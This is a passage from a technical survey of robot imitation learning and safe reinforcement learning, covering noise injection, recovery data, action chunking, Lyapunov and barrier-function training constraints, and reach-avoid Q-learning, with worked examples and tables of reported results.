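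DART sets the noise to resemble the trained policy's error. It draws the noise from a Gaussian distribution and re-estimates the noise level over several rounds, as *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains. On the humanoid, the supervisor lost only 5% of its reward during collection. In physical trials with human supervisors, a robot trained with DART to grasp objects from clutter performed 62% better on average than one trained by plain copying.

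In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue that even this tuning is unnecessary. They prove that adding noise of a fixed size in one round of collection keeps errors from growing exponentially if the expert is stable and the expert, the policy and the dynamics are all smooth. The noise works because it enters through the same actuators as the policy's errors, so it pushes the machine furthest in the directions where those errors would grow most.

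When noise is added to the expert's actions during demonstrations, the training labels must still be the clean actions. Training on noisy labels was catastrophic in a simulation of a running robot called HalfCheetah. Some demonstrations should also have no noise, because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average path, and the policy still needs examples of the original path. With both measures in place, fixed noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah. However, the experts in these tests were trained policies, which do not tire or react late as people do.

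Adding noise is usually safer than letting the learner take control, but the expert must be able to cope with it. If noise nudges the expert in the corridor by up to 5 centimetres at every step, the same recursion with ρ = 0.8 gives an offset of up to 25 centimetres. That much noise would be unsuitable for a path that passes within 25 centimetres of a person. Zhang and colleagues also caution that noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous work.

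### Making up the corrections

Designers can also generate corrective data in simulation, without disturbing a real robot. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a program displaces the simulated robot's arm or makes a grasp fail, and a planner with access to the exact simulated state computes a new plan from there. The training set includes only the recoveries that succeed. It omits the disturbance itself, because a policy trained on whole episodes might learn to drop the object before picking it up.

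*PGDG* (2026) generates recoveries around a single demonstration and checks them with a physics simulator. Both approaches avoid putting people at risk during collection, but they depend on accurate simulators. For example, if the simulated gripper holds an object more firmly than the real one, the policy will learn corrections that fail on the real robot.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, train policies to recover from errors without a simulator or a new expert. Each policy predicts a sequence of future actions. During training, they shift the robot's recorded position slightly and require only the later part of the predicted motion to match the demonstration, so the earlier part can bend back towards the demonstrated path. This made three types of policy more robust on 51 simulated manipulation tasks. The method assumes that the robot can rejoin the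 path within the predicted sequence. Because it changes only the robot's own position, it provides no examples of how to handle an object that has slipped or fallen over.

People can quickly demonstrate how to recover from errors using their own hands. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses first-person recordings of people correcting mistakes to teach a robot when to make a correction and how large it should be. A human hand moves differently from a gripper, so the robot still learns from robot data the direction of the correction, the contact and the actions it can execute.

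Failed runs are useful too, as long as the policy doesn't copy the failure. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) uses them to find where the policy goes wrong. A separate teacher policy then tries to continue from there, and only its accepted actions become training labels.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many current robot policies use action chunking, which means the policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before taking another. This can help when the policy has learned the wrong correction, even though it gives the policy fewer chances to correct itself, which is its main advantage over a stored list of actions.

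Suppose an error shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step if the policy does not react to it. The learned policy reacts wrongly and adds 0.2 of the error in the same direction. With a fresh observation at every step, the error therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and is 4.6 times as large after 16 steps. If the policy instead commits to 16 actions after one observation, only about half of the error is left at the end. The policy has learned to act as if errors fade by a fifth per step, so the reactions in its sequence are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, as fractions of the first error. These wrong reactions fade while the system's own dynamics keep shrinking the error. Chunks of four actions are too short for this, and four of them in a row leave an error 1.7 times as large as the first.

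Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system absorbs errors without feedback, and the policy would be stable under the dynamics implicit in its predictions, then long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially. Robot arms often meet the first condition because a low-level controller holds the gripper at the position the policy commands. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action did not. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

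In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that committing to a sequence of actions matters much in itself. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, a policy that chose a new action at every step from an old observation did at least as well as chunking. One reason is that people react late. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted their actions best. The researchers agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but find that acting on old observations often does the same. They also attribute part of chunking's benefit to the variety of delays that a chunked policy learns, which makes the policy behave like several models combined.

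### How often errors shrink in practice

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, directly tested whether robot policies absorb small errors. The study used twelve simulated tasks, ranging from lifting an object to opening a drawer, from the benchmark collections robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa. Goyal could run a trained policy on ten of the tasks.

At each chosen state, Goyal added random noise to the movement part of one action, scaled to the policy's typical prediction error. The program compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. In the open-loop test, it replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy chose a new action at every step, with the same random draws in both runs so that only the disturbance differed. The growth rate λ is the slope of the logarithm of the gap between the runs, usually over 24 steps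 and averaged over eight repetitions. It corresponds roughly to the logarithm of ρ in the corridor example.

Goyal called a state stable if the fitted rate amounted to at least a halving over the 24 steps, and unstable if it amounted to at least a doubling. In both cases, the rate also had to stand out clearly from the statistical noise. Goyal classified all other states as unresolved.

| Test, over 24 steps | Stable | Unstable | Unresolved |
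|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, share of states in each data set | 0–5.5% | 3.2–31.3% | 67.4–95.6% |
| Closed loop, states per task | 3–88 | Unstable and unresolved together: hundreds | |

States where the error grew in the open-loop test almost never became stable when the policy could react. More often they became unresolved or stayed unstable. The policy's reactions therefore removed some of the growth but seldom clearly shrank the error.

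The states in the large unresolved group are not known to be unstable, and a single error that neither doubles nor halves may do little harm. But a policy makes a new error at every step, and when ρ is near 1 those errors add up, as they did for the robot that ignored its offset.

The results also depend on how many steps are measured. For demonstrations of the lifting task, the unstable share was 21.1% over 24 steps and 69.7% over the first eight, because the gap widened quickly and then levelled off. Part of that early widening may reflect the time the arm takes to carry out the faulty command. The stable share was zero in both cases.

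All the tests were in simulation, with one disturbance at a time, and they measured how errors grew, not task success. But they cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that errors shrink at one fixed rate everywhere, since the rate varied widely even within a task. Goyal suggests training policies on disturbed states and recoveries. That fits the theory, but the study tested no policy trained this way, so it cannot show how much the stable share would rise.

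### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mostly on who can provide the corrections and what a mistake would damage.

| Situation | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An expert can control the machine, and small deviations are harmless | Noise during demonstrations | The disturbed path stays clear of the unsafe set |
| A good simulator and a computed expert exist | DAgger or generated recoveries in simulation | The simulator reproduces failures of the real machine |
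| The policy fails in ways that noise does not produce | DAgger or corrections of failed runs | Somebody can stop the machine in time |
| Only old demonstrations are available | Shifted copies of the recorded positions | The robot can rejoin the path soon enough |

Adding noise during collection is a sensible first step for most machines, because it needs only one round of collection and keeps the expert in control. DAgger is worth the extra effort when the policy's mistakes lead to states that noise does not produce, such as a half-closed drawer. Action chunking can be added to any of these methods if a low-level controller already stabilises the machine, but it is likely to worsen performance on a machine that falls over without constant correction.

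Error on held-out demonstrations is a poor measure of whether there is enough recovery data, because it can fall while the policy gets worse in operation. A better test is to start two runs from almost the same state and see whether they converge. If they keep moving apart, or if the policy succeeds on short tasks but drifts on long ones, the training data probably lacks examples of recovery. Failure on short, undisturbed runs suggests a shortage of demonstrations in general. In *ARSTAG*, for instance, a policy for grasping screws never succeeded when trained on 50 demonstrations but succeeded 62.5% of the time with 1,000.

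A small amount of recovery data may not be enough to show a benefit. *RePO-VLA* (2026) trained two-armed robots with 200 ordinary demonstrations and 50 recovery episodes per task. At that scale, adding whole runs that included failures and recoveries did not consistently improve on an earlier stage of training. With four times as much recovery data, the average success rate on two tasks exceeded that of a standard pretrained policy by 45 percentage points in normal conditions and 55 points under deliberate disturbances.

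Targeted demonstrations can be more useful than more data of the same kind. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) looks for situations where the policy's action changes a great deal in response to an input change that should not affect the task. Collecting demonstrations for those situations improved robustness with far fewer demonstrations than adding them at random.

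## Adding stability and safety terms to imitation training

Recovery data show a policy what to do after an error, but the usual imitation loss still measures only the distance between the policy's action and the expert's, so an error of 0.1 towards a wall counts the same as an error of 0.1 away from it. A designer who knows the goal set, the unsafe set and something about the dynamics can build that knowledge into training. The three main ways are to choose a family of policies that can only converge, to add a penalty for breaking a convergence or safety condition, or to learn a barrier function from the demonstrations.

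### Policies that can only converge

*Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Mixture Models* (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2011) introduced the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS). The policy takes in the position of a robot's hand and returns a velocity. It computes this velocity as a weighted average of the outputs of several linear rules, using nonnegative weights that depend on the position. Training fits the rules and weights to the demonstrations, while requiring that each rule on its own always reduces the distance to the goal.

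Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and one of the rules is

ẋ = −x − 2y,  ẏ = 2x − y

With V = x² + y², this gives V̇ = 2xẋ + 2yẏ = −2V, so the hand spirals in to the goal. A second rule, ẋ = −3x, ẏ = −y, gives V̇ = −6x² − 2y². Any blend of the two has a V̇ between these values, so V falls everywhere except at the goal, including where no demonstration went. The hand therefore converges to the goal even after a push, and the demonstrations affect only the path it takes.

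However, such a policy can copy only motions that continually approach the goal. A hand that has to rise over the rim of a box before coming down inside may need to move away from its target briefly, which these policies cannot do. The proof also assumes that the robot moves at whatever velocity the policy returns. A robot arm with a good low-level controller comes close to this, but the cart from the first section cannot set the angular velocity of its pole directly.

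*Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) uses a Lyapunov function to restrict the actions instead, which also works for machines of the second sort. The expert is a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the start of the plan. The cost of the best plan from a given state serves as the Lyapunov function V. The policy may take any action that lowers V at least λ times as fast as the expert's action u* would, where λ is less than 1.

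For a system with ẋ = u and V = x², suppose the expert's action at x = 1 is −1, so that V̇ = −2. With λ = 0.1, V̇ must be at most −0.2, so any action of −0.1 or below is acceptable. A simple policy can often stay within many such ranges even when it cannot match the expert's exact actions.

Training then proceeds in a loop. A search program looks for a simulated run that misses the goal, then finds a state in that run where the policy's action was outside the permitted range. The learner adds that range to its constraints and computes a new policy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this method to train a policy that steers a simulated car back to the middle of the road with 16 demonstrations, and one that stabilises a simulated aircraft wing with 46. Ordinary regression failed on both tasks in every experiment, even with data from up to about 1,000 starting states, partly because the expert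 often applied the maximum control input, so many different states had the same action.

The loop accepted a policy after a million random simulations and 1,000 targeted searches had found no failure. This is strong evidence that the policy works but not a proof, and the researchers call such a policy "likely correct". The tasks also had no unsafe set, meaning no states that the policy had to avoid.

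### Penalising violations in the loss

A penalty works with any network and needs no special family of policies. Take ẋ = u and V = x² again, and suppose the designer requires V to fall at a rate of at least half its value, so V̇ ≤ −0.5V. At x = 1, the network proposes u = 0.2. Then V̇ = 2xu = 0.4, but the rule allows at most −0.5, so the violation is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The loss for this state is

(u − u_E)² + w · max(0, 2xu + 0.5x²)

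where u_E is the expert's action and w is the weight of the penalty. If the expert's action is −1, the loss is 1.44 + 0.9w. The penalty vanishes once u reaches −0.25, and the imitation term pulls the action the rest of the way to −1. A safety penalty has the same form, with max(0, −ḣ − αh) in place of the last term.

The penalty matters more when the demonstration breaks the rule. Suppose the expert paused at x = 1, so u_E = 0. With w = 0.1, the best action is −0.1, which still breaks the rule. With w at 0.25 or more, the best action is −0.25, the closest action to the expert's that satisfies the rule. So a finite weight is enough, as it was for the failure penalties that Massiani and colleagues studied.

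If the designer instead squares the violation to make the loss smoother, the best action leaves a violation of 0.5/(1 + 4w), which is 0.1 for w = 1 and about 0.012 for w = 10, but never zero. Cao and Borrelli (2026) prove more generally in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that if the imitation loss still pulls towards forbidden actions at the best permitted ones, no finite weight on a squared penalty makes those permitted actions optimal. Larger weights bring the policy closer to them but require smaller training steps, which slows learning.

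### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli train the policy with one step towards the expert's actions, then several steps towards the nearest safe actions, rather than adding the two losses together. In the example with the pause, an imitation step might move the action from −0.25 halfway to the expert's 0, which gives −0.125. If each safety step then halves the distance back to the permitted range, the action is about 0.016 outside it after three steps and 0.0005 outside after eight. The designer can shrink the remaining violation towards zero by slowly increasing the number of safety steps during training.

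In a real network, correcting the action in one state also changes the actions in others. The proof therefore assumes that each safety step still moves the actions as a whole consistently towards the safe ones. It covers only the states in the training data.

The main test used a simulated race car. During training, a program looked for the safe action closest to the network's. An action counted as safe if the car could then brake towards the centre line without leaving the track. In the final tests, the network drove without a run-time filter.

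| Training method | Runs that broke the limits | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of an expert with a safety filter | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Penalty with weight 0.1, the best tried | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Penalty with weight 10 | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 s |
| Alternating steps with weight 10 | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

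Training on safe labels alone did not make the policy safe. The filtered expert never broke the limits, but the network that copied it did in one of 15 runs.

Alternating steps gave by far the best result, but only when the weight, which in this method sets the size of the safety steps, was large enough. With weights of 1 or less, 137 of 1,080 runs broke the limits, compared with 98 of 1,080 for the penalty method. The designer still has to choose the weight, but that is easier because increasing it did not slow the car down.

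The theory does not explain the improvement. Only 6–7.5% of the states in the safety steps needed correcting, and about 90% of the squared change in the network's output occurred on states that needed no correction. The benefit came through the training data. The study used DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner visits, so a safer learner collected different states. When Cao and Borrelli trained a plain imitation policy from scratch on the data from an alternating run, it broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 of 360 when they used the data from a plain run.

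### Matching how the expert would react

A robot trained only on demonstrations from the middle of a corridor cannot tell how the expert would correct an offset. If the expert is a program, the designer can compute this without demonstrating it. For example, if the expert's action at offset x is u = −0.2x, its slope is −0.2 even at x = 0, where the action itself is zero. Taylor-series imitation learning adds the difference between the policy's slope and the expert's to the loss. In the middle of the corridor, a policy with u = 0.1x + 0.01 differs from the expert's action by only 0.01, but its slope is wrong by 0.3, so the total loss is 0.31. The slope term therefore detects an error that would have driven the robot into the wall.

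Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, combine this with two other components. One is an adaptive controller, which predicts the machine's motion, compares the prediction with what happens, and adds a command to cancel the difference. It can handle some changes in the dynamics that training on the expert's states cannot, but it can cancel only disturbances that act through the same channels as its own commands.

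The other component is a safety penalty with a margin for the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the limit is x ≤ 0.8. The penalty begins when the predicted next position exceeds

0.8 − r/√(δ/n)

where r is the radius of the uncertainty, δ is the accepted risk and n is the number of limits. With r = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and n = 2, the penalty begins at about 0.74. With r = 0.05, it begins at about 0.48.

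The researchers trained the policies on ten expert flights of a simulated drone, then tested them under random noise and varying forces. The expert flies in a circle of radius 0.8 that touches the safety limits at x = 0.8 and y = 0.8, so even a small disturbance can push the drone across them. With slope matching alone, the drone drifted off the circle. The adaptive controller brought it closer to the circle, but the drone still entered the unsafe region. Only the policy with the safety penalty stayed out, by leaving the circle near the limits.

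These results are less conclusive than those for the race car because Aboudonia and Hovakimyan plot trajectories but give no violation rates. They also chose r by trial and error, which is a serious gap because r strongly affects the margin. In principle, a theorem about the adaptive controller gives a value for r, but that value depends on the policy, and training the policy requires r. The penalty covers only one step ahead from the expert's states, though the researchers say it could cover more.

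### Gaps between the training states

A policy can fail even when the penalty is zero at every training state. Suppose the network returns u = −0.3 at the training states x = 1 and x = 1.1. Both actions satisfy V̇ ≤ −0.5V, so the penalty is zero. But if the network returns u = 0.2 at x = 1.05, its output must cross zero somewhere between 1.05 and 1.1. A system that starts at 1.1 will stop at that crossing and never reach the goal.

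More samples shrink the gaps between tested points but do not eliminate them. To rule out failure in the gaps, the designer needs a limit on how quickly the network's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If a condition holds with a margin of 0.01 at a sample and can worsen by at most 0.6 per unit of distance, it must hold everywhere within about 0.0167 of that sample. Proving the condition for a whole region therefore requires a margin at the samples, a function that changes slowly enough, and samples that are close enough together.

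### Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to a barrier function h. The method requires known dynamics and state-action pairs from a safe expert. Small balls around the expert states together form the region that the demonstrations cover, which must lie outside the unsafe set. The boundary samples come from a thin layer around this region. The learned h must be positive well inside the region and negative in the layer, and the expert's actions must satisfy the barrier condition.

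| Samples | Condition on each sample | Largest distance from any state to a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expert states well inside the region | h ≥ a | a/L |
| Boundary samples in the layer | h ≤ −b | Less than b/L |
| All expert states, with their actions | ḣ + αh ≥ c | c/M |

Here a, b and c are positive margins, L limits how quickly h changes with the state, and M limits how quickly ḣ + αh changes with the state when the expert's action is held fixed. The first condition leaves out expert states close to the layer, because h needs some distance to fall from a to −b without becoming too steep. Robey and colleagues prove that if all the conditions hold, every state in the region has an action that satisfies the barrier condition, so some controller can keep the system safe.

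The derivative condition is the least likely of the three to be met by chance. A function that only separates safe states from unsafe ones could be positive in a state where a crash is already unavoidable. Checking the condition for the expert's action at each state rules this out. The condition also affects what the expert should demonstrate, because steering firmly away from danger makes ḣ large, which leaves a wider margin and allows the samples to be further apart.

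For a neural network, Robey and colleagues turn the three conditions into penalties like the one above and check the conditions after training. On a two-dimensional problem, they used a simpler type of function and reported that every condition held. The margins were a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.01, with expert samples about 0.017 apart and boundary samples 0.033 apart. With these values, L can be at most 6 and M at most 0.6. The check was not quite as strict as the theorem because it took L and M from the slope at each sample, which may be steeper nearby.

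They also trained a network to keep two simulated aircraft apart, once with demonstrations from a controller and once with demonstrations from people playing a simple video game. Both resulting barrier functions prevented collisions from every starting position tested. These networks had no comparable proof, partly because it is difficult to bound how quickly a network's slope changes.

The number of samples needed is a greater obstacle. A spacing of 0.017 requires about 60 samples along each unit of length, or 3,600 for a unit square. The two aircraft together have six state variables, and the same grid in six dimensions would need about 47 billion samples. Demonstrations reduce the number of samples by limiting the region to states the expert visits, but that number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

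A barrier function also does not make the imitating policy safe by itself, because it shows only that a safe action exists, and the policy may still choose an unsafe one. The designer has to either penalise the policy during training for violating the barrier condition or use the function to correct the policy's actions at run time, as Robey and colleagues did.

### When the expert never goes near the unsafe set

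The boundary samples in this method lie just outside the region that the expert visited, and they are not known to be dangerous. If the expert always stays within 30 centimetres of the middle of a corridor, the learned barrier function will rule out an offset of 40 centimetres even if the wall is a metre away. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when the robot has to go around somebody standing in the middle of the corridor.

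Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, get better data by sampling an expert's actions densely along the true boundary of the safe set, then train a network to copy them. They assume that the designer already has a barrier function and an expert that satisfies it with some margin. The network's error acts like a disturbance, and the expert's margin absorbs most of it.

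Let e be the network's largest error on the samples plus the most its action can change between a sample and a nearby state. If the expert is robust enough and α = 1, the theorem guarantees that h never falls below −e²/(2φ), where φ measures the expert's robustness. With φ = 2 and e = 0.2, this lower limit is −0.01. Halving e brings the limit four times closer to zero. The policy therefore provably stays within a set slightly larger than the original one, so the designer should leave that much room between the original set and any dangerous state.

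Unlike the barrier function of Robey and colleagues, this guarantee applies to the imitating policy itself. It held in simulations of a pendulum and a car that steered using camera images. The value of h never fell below 0.028 in the one-second pendulum runs or 0.030 in the three-second car runs, so neither system left even the original safe set. But Cosner and colleagues say the car's settings were probably weaker than the theorem requires, so the proof does not cover that result. Sampling along the whole boundary would also be hard with a real car.

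Another option is to use the learner's own mistakes. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, need only recordings of the expert's states, without actions or safety labels. They build on adversarial imitation, in which one network (the discriminator) learns to distinguish the expert's motion from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for motion that looks like the expert's. They replace the discriminator's usual score for a move from state s to state s′ with

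h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s)

This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. With α = 0.1, a move from h = 1 to 0.95 scores 0.05, and a move to 0.8 scores −0.1. Training raises h on the expert's states and lowers it on the learner's, assuming that the expert is safe and the learner is not.

The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale car. The expert's recordings contained no obstacles, but the learner practised in simulation among randomly placed ones. Because obstacles appeared only in the learner's data, the barrier function could learn to associate them with danger. The researchers then tested each policy 20 times on the real car, with obstacles in new positions. They compared two existing methods: GAIL, which trains a policy network, and MPAIL, which plans ahead.

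| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier terms | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier terms | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

This is encouraging for changed surroundings, but 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The car also relied on a motion-capture system for the exact positions of the obstacles. In simulation, a third existing method, AIRL, had no collisions even without the barrier terms, so the learner's safety does not always depend on those terms. The learner still collides while the barrier function is being learned, so it makes sense to train it in simulation.

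The assumptions that the learner's states are unsafe and the expert's are safe can also fail. As the learner improves, more of its states are safe, but training still labels them unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become too cautious when the expert shows only a few of the possible routes. The expert may also be unsafe. In Cao and Borrelli's unfiltered data, the racing expert broke the track limits in 31 of 120 runs, so a barrier function that treated all its states as safe would have learned the wrong boundary.

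### When convergence and safety conflict

GAIL with barrier terms never hit anything but reached the goal only once in 20 attempts. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to differences between the simulation and the real car and to the lack of planning. A policy can also fail to reach the goal because its training conditions contradict each other.

Suppose the goal is at x = 0 and a wall is behind it at x = −0.1. With ẋ = u, the convergence rule V̇ ≤ −0.5V requires u ≤ −0.25x. With the barrier function h = x + 0.1 and α = 0.2, the safety rule requires u ≥ −0.2(x + 0.1). At x = 1, u must be at most −0.25 and at least −0.22, so no action satisfies both rules, even though the goal is easy to reach safely. Raising α to 0.25 removes the conflict for every x above zero.

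An obstacle between the robot and its goal creates a conflict that no choice of α can remove. For example, if the goal is at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centered at (1, 0), a robot touching the obstacle's far side at (1.5, 0) must move left, into the obstacle, to reduce its squared distance from the goal. Moving sideways does not change the distance at that instant. The robot could still drive around the obstacle, but V would have to measure something like the length of that route instead of straight-line distance. A SEDS policy has the same difficulty because each of its rules reduces the straight-line distance.

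Penalties do not reveal such conflicts. In the example with the wall, suppose the imitation term is left out and the penalties for breaking the convergence and safety rules have weights w₁ and w₂. If w₂ is more than twice w₁, the best action is −0.22, which is safe but too slow for the convergence rule. If w₂ is less than twice w₁, the best action is −0.25, which breaks the safety rule. With squared penalties, the best action lies between these two and breaks both rules. In each case the training loss levels off above zero, as it would if the network were too small or had not trained long enough.

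The designer can look for conflicts between the two rules before training. For many machines, including the cart, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so both rules are linear in the action. The designer can therefore check, with a short calculation at each sampled state, whether any permitted action satisfies both. If none does, the designer can lower the required rate of convergence, change V or enforce only the safety rule.

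## Training by reinforcement to reach the goal while avoiding unsafe states

When no suitable expert is available, the designer can use reinforcement learning. How the trained policy behaves around unsafe states then depends on what its score measures.

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time towards a goal that is two steps away through a hazard, or three steps away by safe cells. Crossing the hazard does harm but does not end the trip. The designer could train the robot with any of three objectives:

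| Objective | Best policy in this corridor |
|---|---|
| Sum of rewards, with one point for arriving | Always crosses the hazard |
| The same sum, with a limit of 0.1 on the average harm per episode | Crosses the hazard in one episode in ten |
| Reach-avoid value, which depends on the worst moment before arrival | Always takes the detour |

Discounting makes the sum of rewards higher for the two-step route through the hazard than for the three-step route. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so the point for arriving is worth 0.9 by the two-step route and 0.81 by the three-step route.

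### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the policy two scores, a reward r to maximise and a cost c to keep within a limit d:

maximise the average of Σ γᵗrₜ, with the average of Σ cₜ at most d

Let the cost be 1 for entering the hazard, and let the limit d be 0.1 per episode on average. A policy that crosses the hazard in one episode in ten just meets this limit. It earns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.819 on average, slightly more than the 0.81 for always taking the detour. The best policy therefore uses the whole allowance, and one episode in ten is harmful.

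A limit on average cost suits a specification that accepts a stated risk, such as a collision on at most 2% of trips. But the designer needs to check what the average covers, because a robot that starts equally often from ten places can meet a limit of 0.1 by doing harm every time from one of them and never from the other nine. Many algorithms also discount the cost. With γ = 0.99, harm at step 100 counts for about 0.37, so a limit of 0.1 would allow harm at that step in about 27% of episodes.

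A common training method replaces the limit with a penalty whose weight, λ, changes during training. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. The program raises λ when the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when the average cost is below d. In the corridor, the policy always crosses the hazard while λ is below 0.09 and always takes the detour while λ is above it, so λ hovers around 0.09 and the policy keeps switching between the two routes. The average cost over many rounds of training can meet the limit even if the last policy crosses the hazard every time, so the designer should test the policy that will run on the machine.

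A limit of zero rules out the hazard, but λ can never fall because the cost is never below zero. Every accident during exploration raises λ further, so the robot may learn not to move at all, as it does with very large fixed penalties.

### A value that depends on the worst moment

In a sum over time, good moments can make up for a bad one. Hsu and colleagues prevent this by using a value built from the goal margin G(s) and the safety margin U(s). Their signs are reversed from the earlier examples, so G is negative inside the goal set and U is positive inside the unsafe set.

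If a run counts as finished at step τ, its score is the largest of G at that step and all the values of U up to then. The value J of the whole run is the lowest score over all possible finishing steps:

J = min over τ of max{G(s_τ), U(s₀), U(s₁), …, U(s_τ)}

For example, if G is 2, 1 and −0.2 over a run of three states, and U is −3, −0.5 and −1, then finishing at the first, second or third step gives a score of 2, 1 or −0.2 respectively, so J = −0.2. A negative value means the machine arrived safely. If U had been 0.3 in the second state, finishing at the third step would have given a score of 0.3 instead, and J would have been positive however far inside the goal set the run ended.

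Training needs an equation that links the value of a state to the value of the next state, s′. In any state, the run can finish, with a score of max{G(s), U(s)}. It can also continue with the best available action, in which case the score is the larger of U(s) and J(s′), because the present danger still counts. The better of these two options is

J(s) = max{U(s), min{G(s), min over actions of J(s′)}}

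The innermost minimum selects the best action, and the next minimum selects the better of finishing and continuing. Because of the maximum, nothing the machine does later can cancel the danger it is in now.

### Why learning needs a discount

This equation can have more than one solution. Suppose G and U are each either 1 or −1, and a robot is in a safe room with no route to its goal. The correct value is 1, because the robot never arrives. But if training starts with a guess of −1 for every cell in the room, the right-hand side is max{−1, min{1, −1}}, which is −1 again. Further training never corrects the error, because each cell's value is updated from the equally wrong values of its neighbours.

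Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ below 1:

J(s) = (1 − γ) max{G(s), U(s)} + γ max{U(s), min{G(s), min over actions of J(s′)}}

This is like a run that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The first term is the machine's score in its current state, which applies if the run ends now. The second term is the earlier equation, which applies if the run continues. In the closed room with γ = 0.9, the first update changes the guess from −1 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The value becomes positive after seven updates and then approaches 1.

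Learning converges from any first guess because taking a maximum or minimum never widens the largest gap between two sets of estimates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. If two guesses differ by at most 2, they differ by less than 0.1 after 29 rounds of updates with γ = 0.9, or after 299 rounds with γ = 0.99. This property, called contraction, implies that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updates lead to it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on the same property for its discounted equation.

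The discount also makes the values pessimistic. Along a safe route, each step away from the goal gives J(s) = (1 − γ) + γJ(s′), starting from −1 at the goal itself. A safe route of n steps therefore has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the three-step detour scores 1 − 2 × 0.729 = −0.458 and the route through the hazard scores 1, so the policy takes the detour. But the value of a safe route turns positive once γⁿ falls below one half:

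| Discount factor γ | Longest safe route with a negative value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps |

A designer who trusts the sign of J would wrongly reject every starting state further away than this. The limit also depends on the margins. If G were 0.1 instead of 1 outside the goal set, safe routes of up to 22 steps would have negative values at γ = 0.9. But many of those values would be so close to zero that a small error would change their sign.

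Hsu and colleagues prove that every state where the exact solution J is at or below zero lies inside the true reach-avoid set. Adding the first term can only raise J, because finishing now is never better than having the choice to finish or continue. As γ approaches 1, the states with J at or below zero fill the true set, under mild conditions on its shape.

This depends on the problem having a goal. In a problem that only requires the machine to avoid the unsafe set, the first term scores a state as safe if nothing has gone wrong yet. With the same margins of ±1, a car that is certain to crash in n steps has the value −1 + 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9 this is negative for n = 7 or more, so the car counts as safe even though it will certainly crash.

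### The comparison with ordinary Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. Hsu and colleagues replaced the usual update with the discounted reach-avoid equation and compared the two versions on a simulated particle. The particle moves upwards at constant speed and can only drift left, drift right or go straight. It must enter a target box without touching three obstacles or leaving the area.

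The ordinary version earned one point for entering the target and lost ρ points for entering the unsafe set. The researchers trained a small neural network 50 times for each version, with 400,000 updates per run. With ρ = 0.1, the ordinary version learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid version. With ρ = 1, it found a reasonable reach-avoid set, but its final success rate was lower than the reach-avoid version's. Its paths often passed close to the obstacles because its reward did not depend on how far away they were.

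They then tried a layout with two thin obstacles. When training episodes continued after a collision, ordinary Q-learning produced the right result only if the particle started near the target. Ending each episode at the first collision helped, especially at the sides, but the particle still hit the obstacles when it started directly behind them. The reach-avoid version succeeded nearly everywhere that success was possible, except near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set.

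The reach-avoid version used a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, while the ordinary version used γ = 0.95, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to 0.6% of its value. This favours the reach-avoid version and may explain some of the ordinary version's trouble with distant starts. The difference in clearance is better evidence for the new objective, because the ordinary reward ignores clearance whatever the discount factor.

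### What a neural network does to the proof

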